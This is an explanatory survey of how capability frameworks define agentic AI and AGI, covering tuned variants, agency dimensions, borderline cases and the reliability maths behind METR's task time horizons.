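# Definitions of agentic AI, AGI and their task-tuned variants in AI capability-level frameworks

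## What capability levels classify

Capability levels are named steps on a scale of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. A system is at a level once it meets that level's condition. Researchers and AI companies use these scales to compare systems and to decide which precautions a system needs. Forecasters use them to define what they are predicting.

Some of the conditions describe what a system can do. In the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a level 3 language system reliably interprets and generates correct meanings and can score essays, while a level 4 system also reads context appropriately and handles a very diverse set of languages. Other conditions are percentiles. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, and its "Expert"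 level starts at the 90th percentile of those adults.

Much of the argument about AI capability scales concerns two terms, "agentic AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Agentic AI is, roughly, AI that acts towards a goal over many steps instead of answering one question at a time. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Both terms are widely used, but people disagree about when a system qualifies as either.

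### Why a date needs a threshold

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review AGI forecasts for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They describe AGI as "a family of related concepts" rather than a single threshold. The choice of concept can greatly change a forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fact that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but they also list it among the framing effects that are a problem for expert surveys. Either way, the statement "researchers expect AGI in 2047" is of little use without the question the researchers were asked.

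Even a named threshold can be defined inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. The second threshold is much lower, because a system could meet it and still be worse than people at thousands of tasks.

Stating the threshold does not end the disagreement. The same review finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions when they share a definition. Predicted dates can also refer to different events, since a capability can exist inside one company long before it changes the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

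One response is to drop the AGI threshold altogether. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI abilities are uneven and will not all arrive together, so there is no single point at which AGI is reached, and policy should instead track a few dangerous abilities (sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research). A system could matter a great deal for national security and still not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* similarly recommends asking when several intermediate levels will arrive, in what order and how far apart, rather than asking for one date for "transformative AI" (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did).

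This seems right as advice about what to forecast, but it doesn't remove the need for thresholds. As with any expert-level capability, someone has to specify which tasks and which experts define "expert-level virology" before a predicted date for it means anything. The narrower field makes those choices easier.

### Which system gets the level

A threshold also has to specify which system must cross it. Suppose a company releases a general coding agent. A programmer describes a bug in ordinary language, and the agent reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if the tests fail.

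The agent is built around a model, a neural network whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) turn input text into output text. The model cannot open a file by itself. It needs a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its memory, gives it tools and carries out its actions. The base system is the model and harness together, as the company releases them for general use. A base system is different from a base model, which has only been through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text, and has not yet been trained to follow instructions. The coding agent is a base system whose model stopped being a base model well before release.

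Now a security team adapts the agent to find flaws in software. The team trains the model further on old vulnerabilities, adds a debugger to its tools, rewrites its instructions and sets up the harness to go through a program one function at a time. The result is a tuned variant, a base system adapted to one task or domain by further training, prompts, tools, a special harness or any combination of these.

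*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) has a compact notation that helps to show where each change falls. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and holds a memory $m_t$. It then picks an action $a_t$ by a rule $\pi$, called the policy, whose parameters are $\theta$:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, m_t)$$

A second rule, $\mu$, combines the old memory with the observation and the action to give the memory for the next step:

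$$m_{t+1} = \mu(m_t, o_t, a_t)$$ Actions can be tool calls, messages or text. In the coding agent, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and the harness settles most of the rest: what reaches the model as $o_t$, how $\mu$ works, and which tools exist to call. The security team's extra training changes $\theta$. The debugger adds to the available actions, and going function by function changes the order of the observations. If the team had stopped at the debugger and the new order, it would have a tuned variant with exactly the same weights as the base system. So "which model is it?" is not a full description of the thing that gets the level.

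The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says a key challenge for policymakers is that more careful fine-tuning, prompting and tools can significantly change the capabilities of general-purpose AI. Morris and colleagues face a version of this problem in rating DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022. They estimate that it performs at their Expert level because its pictures are better than what most people can draw. But they add that it may only be "Competent" in practice (the level of the median skilled adult), because most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best results.

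At least one forecaster explicitly excludes task-tuned systems. The post *hurtling through 2026* includes a forecast on whether an AI can match a top player with 50 hours of practice at Slay the Spire 2, a card-based video game. The AI must use a generic harness, must not have been fine-tuned for the game, and gets about as much time to learn and practise as the human. AI agents can clearly play the game by now, but the forecaster does not treat the question as settled and notes that one project seems to use a harness highly optimised for the game. Without these conditions, a tuned variant might have settled a forecast meant to be about general-purpose systems.

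### Performance, generality and autonomy

People often conflate three properties when they call a system "more advanced". Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people skilled at it. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Autonomy is how far it may act without a person directing or approving each step.

The flaw-finder shows that performance, generality and autonomy can vary separately. Suppose it is better at finding flaws than the general coding agent. Its generality may well have gone down, if the extra training made it worse at building web pages, or may be much the same. Its autonomy depends on what the security team permits. The team could let it fix flaws overnight unsupervised or require a person to approve every change, and its skill would be the same in both cases. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy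 as something developers can design separately from capability, so an agent that scores well on tests but must consult its user before each action has low autonomy. The separation isn't perfect, because people tend to give more capable systems more freedom. But a scale that counted permission as skill would move the flaw-finder up a level when the team gave it more freedom, even if its skill hadn't changed.

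### Where the terms came from

Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper about arms races. He feared that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would destabilise a confrontation between roughly equal powers. His definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, covers systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace human intelligence at nearly any point in industrial or military operations.

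The term seems to have caught on by a separate route. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he had a book with the provisional title "Real AI", thought this too controversial, and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, came up with Artificial General Intelligence. Goertzel didn't love it, but it beat the other suggestions. He heard about Gubrud only some years afterwards. (Accounts differ a little on the date: Morris and colleagues have 2001, and the newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)* has 2002.)

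The idea that AGI must be able to learn, not just know a lot, is about as old as the term. Goertzel's loose definition, which the essay quotes, includes the ability to learn to solve problems that a system did not know about when it was created. Gubrud's definition includes acquiring knowledge.

"Agent" has a much longer history. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, traces artificial agency from cybernetics in 1943 through software engineering, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and philosophy. The index finds no widely accepted definition of "AI agent" and does not choose one. It instead uses a loose set of properties, such as being able to accomplish a goal without precise instructions on how to do it. Some researchers want the term redefined, as in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025).

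*AI Agents and Agentic AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. On this view, a system is more agentic if it can achieve more complex goals, adapts better to changing surroundings and needs less supervision. This suits a scale with levels, but it also means that people have to choose where to draw any line between agentic and non-agentic systems.

### Two working definitions

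A workable definition of agentic AI is a system that pursues a goal fairly reliably through many actions in environments not fully specified in advance. A workable definition of AGI is a system that performs at expert level across most cognitive domains and learns new skills efficiently. Both definitions combine elements from different sources. No published framework appears to use this exact wording or to pair it with separate levels for tuned variants.

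*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), a study of effects on jobs, defines agentic AI by the sustained pursuit of a goal. Its criteria include receiving a goal rather than a task specification and maintaining state across multiple steps. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* includes a sequence of actions in its definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, includes reliability, meaning consistent performance over time and across repetitions. OpenAI's notion also counts reliability as part of how complex a goal a system can achieve. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes agentic systems as acting in an open-ended environment without pre-defined scripts, and the complexity of that environment helps determine how agentic they are.

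The synthesis also omits two criteria. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* requires that the system finish the work with no human intervention at intermediate steps. This is a condition on autonomy, and under it the flaw-finder would stop being agentic once its team turned on approvals, which seems wrong. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* requires that the actions change the state of other systems. This makes sense for a regulated business, because errors then spread into records and later decisions. But it fits badly with the main example in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, a system that conducts an entire literature review, since searching and summarising papers changes very little outside the review.

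The criterion of expert-level breadth for AGI comes from *AGI*, a short briefing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR uses the term for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that last months. The phrase "most cognitive domains" is close to a level of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), at which an agent operates successfully across most human cognitive task domains.

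The word "expert" makes this definition demanding. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* separates "human-competitive" systems, which perform a broad range of tasks like a typical professional, from "expert-competitive" ones. Morris and colleagues think their Competent level, well below Expert, best matches many earlier definitions of AGI. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may just be comparing AI with people of different skill levels.

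The learning element has two sources. Morris and colleagues argue that learning new skills is essential to generality because nobody can optimise a system in advance for every possible use. The stress on efficiency comes from François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests. *agi (disambiguation)* quotes his view of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", judged relative to what a system already knew and how much experience it had. He argues that efficiency matters because a system can automate ordinary tasks through memorisation alone. METR's definition has no learning requirement, so a system trained on every kind of expert work could meet it and still fall short of Chollet's. The same issue applies on a small scale to the flaw-finder. It is good at finding flaws because a security team supplied the training data, the debugger and the special harness, so its performance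 is weak evidence of how well the coding agent would have learned the skill by itself.

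## Sustained goal-directed action: what makes a system agentic

An agentic system works in a loop, in which it acts, observes the result and uses it to choose its next action. Disagreements about which systems count as agentic are mostly about how much of this loop a system must carry out by itself, and how hard or consequential the work must be.

### The agent loop

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent that an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and asks it to fix this. This goal leaves nearly everything unspecified, including which file contains the fault. The harness gives the model its first observations, such as the list of files and the customers' complaints. The model then makes a plan, perhaps to reproduce the double charge, find the code responsible, change it and run the tests.

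The model then acts by writing the name of a tool and the inputs for it, which programmers call function calling. The harness runs the tool and returns its output as feedback. If the code identified in the plan as the cause turns out to work properly, the model revises the plan and looks at the code that retries failed payments instead. The agent repeats this loop until it stops, for example because the tests pass, it needs a decision from the programmer, or the harness has hit a limit on time or cost.

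In the notation $a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, m_t)$, a policy $\pi_\theta$ picks an action $a_t$ from an observation $o_t$ and a memory $m_t$, which holds the goal and the current plan. The action changes something in the environment, and the policy uses the next observation $o_{t+1}$, which reflects that change, to pick $a_{t+1}$. Feedback is therefore part of the observation and has no separate symbol.

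A chatbot that answers once has a goal (the question) and an observation (the text of the conversation), and it may plan its answer at length. But it stops after answering, so it gets no feedback it could use to revise. If it writes code that crashes, it can correct the code only if the user runs it and pastes in the error, so the user supplies the missing part of the loop. This gap also affects how harm happens. *The AI Agent Index* notes that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, whereas an agentic system can hack a website itself.

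A fixed workflow follows the same steps every time. Take a program that reads each incoming invoice, has a language model extract the amount, enters the amount in the accounts and emails a manager. It acts all day, with real consequences, but a programmer chose the order of the steps in advance. In the notation, $a_t$ is always step $t$ of a list. If a supplier sends a credit note instead of an invoice, the program cannot make a new plan. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, similarly contrasts traditional software, which typically follows a fixed way to solve a problem, with agentic AI, which might come up with different ones. The invoice program contains a language model, but it isn't agentic because the model doesn't choose what happens next.

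In practice the boundary is blurry because workflows can have branches. A programmer could add rules for credit notes, missing amounts and so on, and with enough rules the program would look like an agent when handling ordinary post. The difference would show only in cases that no rule covers. This is a good reason to include environments not fully specified in advance in the definition of agentic AI, because in a fully specified environment a long enough list of rules can do whatever an agent does.

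### What the main definitions measure

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper from OpenAI, define "agenticness" as how far a system "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They split this into four components:

- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts the questions into "law" and "programming".
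- Environmental complexity is how complicated the system's surroundings can be. An expert player of any board game has more of it than an expert player of chess alone.
- Adaptability is how well the system reacts to the unexpected. Human customer-service staff have more of it than rule-based phone systems.
- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with little human intervention. A car that drives itself in certain circumstances has more of it than one that needs constant steering.

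Adaptability and independent execution correspond fairly directly to the loop, but goal complexity doesn't, since a system can answer legal questions without acting on anything. Goal complexity also overlaps with generality. Shavit and colleagues say agenticness is conceptually distinct from generality, but they count the range of achievable goals towards it, and their board-game example is nearly a standard example of one system being more general than another. A framework that rates agenticness and generality separately would therefore count some of the same breadth twice.

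*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) aims to anticipate harm, and it uses the word "agency" partly to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. It lists four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is how far the system can accomplish a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a human intervening. Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if designed to achieve a particular measurable objective, and long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on one another over time. For a literature review, for example, a person using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the document, while a more agentic system could do all of this given only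 the topic.

These two accounts differ on reliability. The OpenAI definition requires a system to achieve its goals, and Shavit and colleagues describe agentic systems as reliable enough for a reasonable user to trust in defined circumstances. In Chan and colleagues' list, underspecification involves being able to accomplish a goal, but none of the four characteristics covers how consistently the system succeeds, and a system could have the other three while usually failing. This makes sense for their purpose, because an incompetent system with direct access to a bank account can do a lot of damage. But a capability scale is supposed to classify what systems can do, so it needs something like the OpenAI condition.

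*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, draws four dimensions from seven earlier definitions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Each has a scale from 0 to 5, and a system's four scores form its "agentic profile". Goal complexity, for example, rises from pursuing one goal directly (GC.1) to breaking a goal into subgoals (GC.3), balancing many difficult subgoals (GC.4) and generating goals without limit (GC.5). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that the length of the tasks a system completes, compared with typical human effort, could serve as a rough measure of goal complexity.

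Efficacy is a system's causal impact on its environment. It depends on how much the system can change and on where it operates. If $i$ is the degree of impact (1 for constrained, 2 for intermediate, 3 for comprehensive) and $j$ the type of environment (1 for simulated, 2 for mediated by people, 3 for physical), the scores in the paper amount to

$$E = i + j - 1$$

and a system that can only observe gets 0.

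This gives odd results in edge cases. A thermostat has very limited effects in a physical environment, so it would score E.3, the same score Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, when it has tools such as control of a web browser. The three environments also leave out live computer systems. An agent that deletes a company's live database is not in a simulation, working through a person or handling a tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the matrix is only initial guidance and that its weightings may need adjusting, but for software agents the missing category is a bigger problem than the weightings.

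### The OECD's two terms

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) instead collects the features that existing definitions mention most often and maps them to the OECD's own definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account of the paper, all 18 sources reviewed mention objectives and outputs (usually actions), most definitions also include autonomy, and only 4 sources mention data or input.

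The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI". An AI agent perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy, uses tools when needed and adapts to changing inputs. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and work on it together for a long time. These systems also operate in less predictable environments with minimal human supervision.

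Here the OECD combines the number of agents, the length of the work, the openness of the environment and the lack of supervision, but a system can have some of these features without the others. One agent could work alone for a day on code it has never seen, while four coordinated agents could spend ten seconds sorting email. Because the OECD uses the word "generally", it is unclear whether either system counts as agentic.

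The number of agents seems like the wrong criterion for a capability scale. Suppose a company replaces a planning agent and three coding agents with a single agent that does the same work equally well. The system's capabilities haven't changed, but it no longer counts as agentic AI under a definition that requires several coordinated agents. The distinction between single-agent and multi-agent systems is more useful for governance, because using several agents makes it harder to oversee the work and to decide who is liable when something goes wrong.

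Definitions also differ on whether agentic AI requires more than one agent. Inria (2026), from the French computing research institute, reports that all the definitions it reviews involve orchestrated collaboration between agents. But Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority, quotes a Spanish regulator whose definition covers "one or more agents", and notes that the ICO uses "agentic AI" for language models connected to tools. Products can be hard to classify too. Darous mentions OpenAI's Codex App, announced in February 2026, as a way to orchestrate several agents that specialise in software development, so the same coding agent might be an "AI agent" when it works alone and part of "agentic AI" when it works with others.

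### Five borderline cases

The table applies the loop and the four accounts to five systems. Only a few of the verdicts come directly from the sources. Shavit and colleagues call Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, an earlier generation of agentic AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the Go program AlphaGo, and the table uses its profile for the chess engine. According to PPC Land, the OECD paper uses the thermostat as an example of autonomy without agency. The other verdicts apply the published definitions, and some are arguable.

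| System | Agent loop | Agenticness (OpenAI) | Four characteristics of agency | Agentic profile | AI agent or agentic AI (OECD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Has feedback, but no planning | Very low | Direct impact; almost nothing left unspecified | A.1, E.3, GC.1, G.1 | Neither |
| Chess engine | Complete, within a game | Agentic, but in a simple environment | High, except for directness of impact | A.3, E.1, GC.2, G.1 | AI agent |
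| Chatbot with search | Complete only if it revises its searches | Low to middling | Some underspecification; little direct impact | About A.2, E.2, GC.3, G.3 | AI agent |
| Scripted invoice workflow | No planning or revision | Low, because it cannot adapt | Direct impact; little underspecification | About A.0, E.2, GC.1, G.1 | Neither |
| Coding agent of 2026 | Complete | High | High; directness depends on approvals | About A.3, E.3, GC.4, G.3 | AI agent; agentic AI if several coordinate for long |

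The oldest definition that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reprint, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, counts anything that senses its environment and acts on it as an agent. A thermostat meets this definition, so feedback alone does not distinguish agentic AI from many household devices. However, a thermostat has no choice about how to reach its goal, since it can only switch the heating on or off.

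The chess engine is harder to classify. It pursues a goal over many moves and replans after each reply, and nobody tells it how to win. But the rules fix every legal position and move in advance, so it fails any definition that requires an environment not fully specified beforehand. Chan and colleagues similarly describe factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, because the robots work strictly within the factory and affect only the product. It seems reasonable to call a chess engine an agent as textbooks define the term, but not an example of agentic AI.

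Whether a chatbot with search is agentic depends on what it does with the results. If it runs one search and summarises what comes back, it is only answering a question. If it reads the results, notices that they concern the wrong person and searches again, it completes the full loop of acting, checking the result and choosing the next action, though it changes nothing outside the conversation. Two products with the same search feature can differ in this way, so a rating should describe behaviour rather than features.

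### Degree or threshold

Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between "agents" and systems like GPT-4, and Chan and colleagues also do not treat agency as binary. The coding agent fits this view. It becomes less agentic as its tools are removed one at a time, but there is no obvious point before the last removal when it becomes a chatbot.

The trouble is that several degrees don't add up to one degree. Call one system more agentic than another if it scores at least as high on all four of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions and higher on at least one. They give these profiles for four systems (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality):

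- AlphaGo: (3, 1, 2, 1)
- ChatGPT-3.5, without tools: (2, 2, 3, 3)
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools: (3, 3, 4, 3)
- a Waymo self-driving car: (4, 4, 4, 2)

Claude then ranks above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. The other three of the six possible pairs have no order. The Waymo car is more autonomous than Claude but less general, so neither is "more agentic" until someone decides how to weigh generality against autonomy. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo on three of the four dimensions, although AlphaGo replans after every move and ChatGPT-3.5 just answers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want the profiles to inform governance and don't combine the dimensions into a single score, so the lack of a full ranking isn't an error. But it means that a framework cannot simply use "degree of agenticness" as one axis.

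Even graded accounts of agency contain thresholds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that something that pursues no goal, or cannot influence its environment, is not an agent. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Brinnae Bent explicitly requires an agent to change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep a representation of the environment's state that persists between interactions. A system that meets these conditions is then rated on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (roughly, consistent operation over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Simple chatbots and static expert systems do not meet the conditions, while a robot vacuum cleaner does but rates low on most dimensions.

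Combining a threshold with degrees seems right, but this threshold is a problem because Bent says that an agent's goals should adapt to the environment rather than be fixed optimisation targets. Read strictly, this excludes game-playing systems trained by reward, which have been called "agents" in a fairly settled sense for decades. It also fits poorly with the vacuum cleaner, whose single objective is a clean floor. Bent accepts that language models with tools are an edge case, and that systems with similar designs may fall on different sides of the threshold depending on implementation details.

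A simpler threshold is that the system chooses its next step based on the results of its earlier steps, in situations where nobody scripted the choice. The coding agent meets this threshold, but the scripted workflow does not. The threshold's exact placement is partly a convention, like the age of majority, and some cases will remain difficult.

### Whose goal?

Some definitions also require the goal to be the system's own. Franklin and Graesser's 1997 definition, one of the seven that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare, describes an autonomous agent as acting "in pursuit of its own agenda". According to PPC Land, the OECD paper includes independent goal formulation in agency. By contrast, Shavit and colleagues generally think of agentic systems as pursuing goals that people define, and Wooldridge's 1999 definition requires only that agents meet their design objectives.

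If "own goal" means the final goal, the requirement is too strict. The programmer told the coding agent to stop the double charges, but an employee given the same instruction would still have agency. In principal-agent theory, the part of economics that Chan and colleagues draw on, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf. A coding agent that invented its own final goals would be a faulty product.

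The agent set its own subgoals when it chose to reproduce the error and look at the retry code, which the invoice workflow cannot do. The relevant question is therefore how much the goal leaves open, which Chan and colleagues call underspecification. GC.5, the top level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal-complexity scale, combines two separate abilities, interpreting underspecified objectives and generating one's own goal structures without limit. Coding agents interpret vague requests all the time, but this does not suggest that they are about to choose their own purposes.

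A philosophical version of the requirement holds that action needs an intention made up of beliefs and desires. Both Chan and colleagues and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set this aside and look at behaviour, so a robot can cross a room in pursuit of a goal without having anything like a person's beliefs about the room. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper hosted by the University of Michigan, describes agency in similarly broad terms, as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. A critic could reply that behaviour is too weak a test, because a thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees. This is a fair objection to using goal-directedness alone, but it has less force against a definition that also requires planning and an underspecified goal.

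### Has "agent" lost its meaning?

Bent complains in the title that people now apply "agent" to so many things that readers can no longer tell from the word what a system does. One of Bent's examples is a pair of papers from the same AI conference, both with "agent" in the title. In one, the agents are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and in the other, they are programs trained with rewards to play hide and seek.

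Companies also define agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* quotes OpenAI's current definition of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". LangChain, which makes software for building agents, only requires that a language model decide an application's control flow (the order in which its parts run). By that definition, a program in which a model picks one of two branches is an agent, even if it does nothing independently.

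"Agentic AI" has another meaning in business software. Workday's *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* says that agents don't operate on their own and rely on agentic AI, "the thinker," to interpret objectives and orchestrate the steps. This resembles the OECD's distinction, but the OECD uses "agentic AI" for the whole group of coordinated agents, while Workday uses it for the part that directs them. Workday's definition also contradicts OpenAI's, in which working independently is central to being an agent. A coding agent that makes its own plan fits Workday's scheme badly because it is both the planner and the worker. As a vendor's marketing page, the source is better evidence of how companies sell software than of how the software works. Darous notes a similar drift in consumer products, where Siri and Alexa used to be called "voice assistants" and people increasingly call comparable tools "conversational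 agents", although what they do has changed less than the label.

Bent argues that the confusion makes research harder to reproduce and could lead to policies based on obsolete definitions. *Defining AI Agents* adds evidence from a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, in which participants were unsure what the agents could do and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Some hesitated to give instructions because they didn't know how far the agent might go. It's not clear how much a better definition would reduce these problems, because a user who knows what "agent" means still doesn't know whether a particular agent will send an email without asking.

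One reply, which Bent attributes to researchers such as Andrew Ng, is that strict boundaries could stifle creativity and shut out useful work. This is a decent reason for a conference to accept papers on both medical hierarchies and hide and seek, but it doesn't help someone who has to compare their results. Another reply is that the field has lived with the problem for a long time. Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term", but added that the lack of an agreed definition wasn't necessarily a problem. Some critics have a different objection to the word, which is that calling software an agent can hide the people responsible for it. Chan and colleagues share this worry but keep the word. They point out that the law can hold employers liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, so treating something as an agent need not excuse whoever put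 it to work.

"Diluted beyond utility" seems too strong. The OECD found objectives and outputs in all 18 sources, which suggests that the definitions share a common core and mostly disagree about borderline cases or what to add. But a buyer or a regulator learns very little from the word alone. If a vendor calls the invoice program an agent, it is more useful to know that the program changes the accounts without anyone checking, and that it will do the same thing with a credit note as with an invoice.

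## Reasonable reliability in open-ended environments

Under the working definition, an agentic system pursues its goals fairly reliably. Nobody can use that condition to classify real systems without a numerical threshold. If a coding agent fixes 70% of the bugs a programmer gives it, whether that is reliable enough depends on what happens with the other 30%.

If a fix takes the programmer three hours by hand, and checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes and catches every bad fix, the agent saves time as long as it succeeds more than one time in nine. But if nobody checks, and each bad fix leads to 40 hours of repairs and refunds, then with success probability $p$ the agent saves an average of $3p - 40(1-p)$ hours per bug, so it saves time only if $p$ is above about 93%.

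A system's capability level shouldn't depend on how much it costs one user to fix its mistakes. It makes more sense for a framework to specify a success rate and a set of tasks, and let users decide whether that rate is enough for them. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Niclas Flehmig and colleagues define reliability as consistency, but they measure it by the share of tasks the system completes correctly. They need the success rate because a system that fails every time is perfectly consistent.

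### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks are hard to do reliably because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, then the probability of finishing $n$ steps is $p^n$. At 99% per step over 100 steps, this is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

and over 200 steps it is about 13%. To finish 100 steps 80% of the time, the agent needs to get 99.8% of steps right, and to finish them 99% of the time it needs 99.99%. On a test of single steps, people would barely notice the difference between these agents.

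This fits an observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills for any single step. But the formula is too pessimistic for an agent that checks its own work. Suppose the agent fixes 90% of its mistakes, for example because a test fails after a bad edit. Then only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes, and it finishes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Checking afterward doesn't help with steps that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to every customer.

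The independence assumption is also doubtful. An agent that misdiagnoses a bug at step 3 will probably make many wrong edits afterwards because of it. When errors cluster like this, more runs have no errors at all for the same average error rate. So although $p^n$ is a good reason to worry about long tasks, it doesn't reliably predict how often a particular agent will finish one.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

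A similar calculation applies to whole tasks. Researchers often use pass@k for the probability that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all $k$ do. With independent tries and a success probability of $p$ on each, the values are $1-(1-p)^k$ and $p^k$. For eight tries:

| Success per try | At least one of eight succeeds | All eight succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
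| 80% | More than 99.99% | 17% |
| 90% | More than 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | More than 99.99% | 92% |

Which column is relevant depends on how the agent is used. A mathematician with a proof-checking program can run the agent eight times and keep a proof that works. A bank that uses the agent for eight customers' transfers needs all eight to go through. A company that advertises the middle column to the bank is giving it an accurate but nearly useless number.

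In practice, tries are far from independent. In the FAQ to its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each try at a mixed task had a 50% chance of success, the average success rate would also be 50%. GPT-5 would then succeed on all eight tries for about 33% of tasks, and at least once for about 67%. If tries were independent, with a 50% chance of success on every task, those figures would be 0.4% and 99.6%.

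*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds the same pattern across METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one system on one task, the runs either all succeed or all fail. The figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent, with the success probabilities from a standard fit.

Much of what looks like erratic behaviour comes from a fairly stable set of tasks that the system can't do. A company that gives the agent the same job every day can therefore learn from a few trials whether it works. This is less helpful when every job is new, and retrying a failed task often won't work. A 50% success rate could mean that the agent consistently fails half the tasks or that it fails each task about half the time, so a framework should also require the results of repeated runs.

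### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure that combines reliability with task size. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% version, the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

To measure how long each task takes people, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt it with generally the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. People typically make about four attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used a value supplied by an expert.

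Each agent then attempts each task several times. METR now launches six runs per task, while Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight for the original method. A program scores every run as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve for the probability $p$ that the agent succeeds on a task with human time $t$:

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher $\alpha$ means a more capable agent, and $\beta$ determines how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is $t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80% the odds are 4, which gives

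$$\frac{t_{50}}{t_{80}} = 2^{(\ln 4)/\beta}$$

The gap between the two horizons therefore depends only on $\beta$, and it shrinks as the curve gets steeper.

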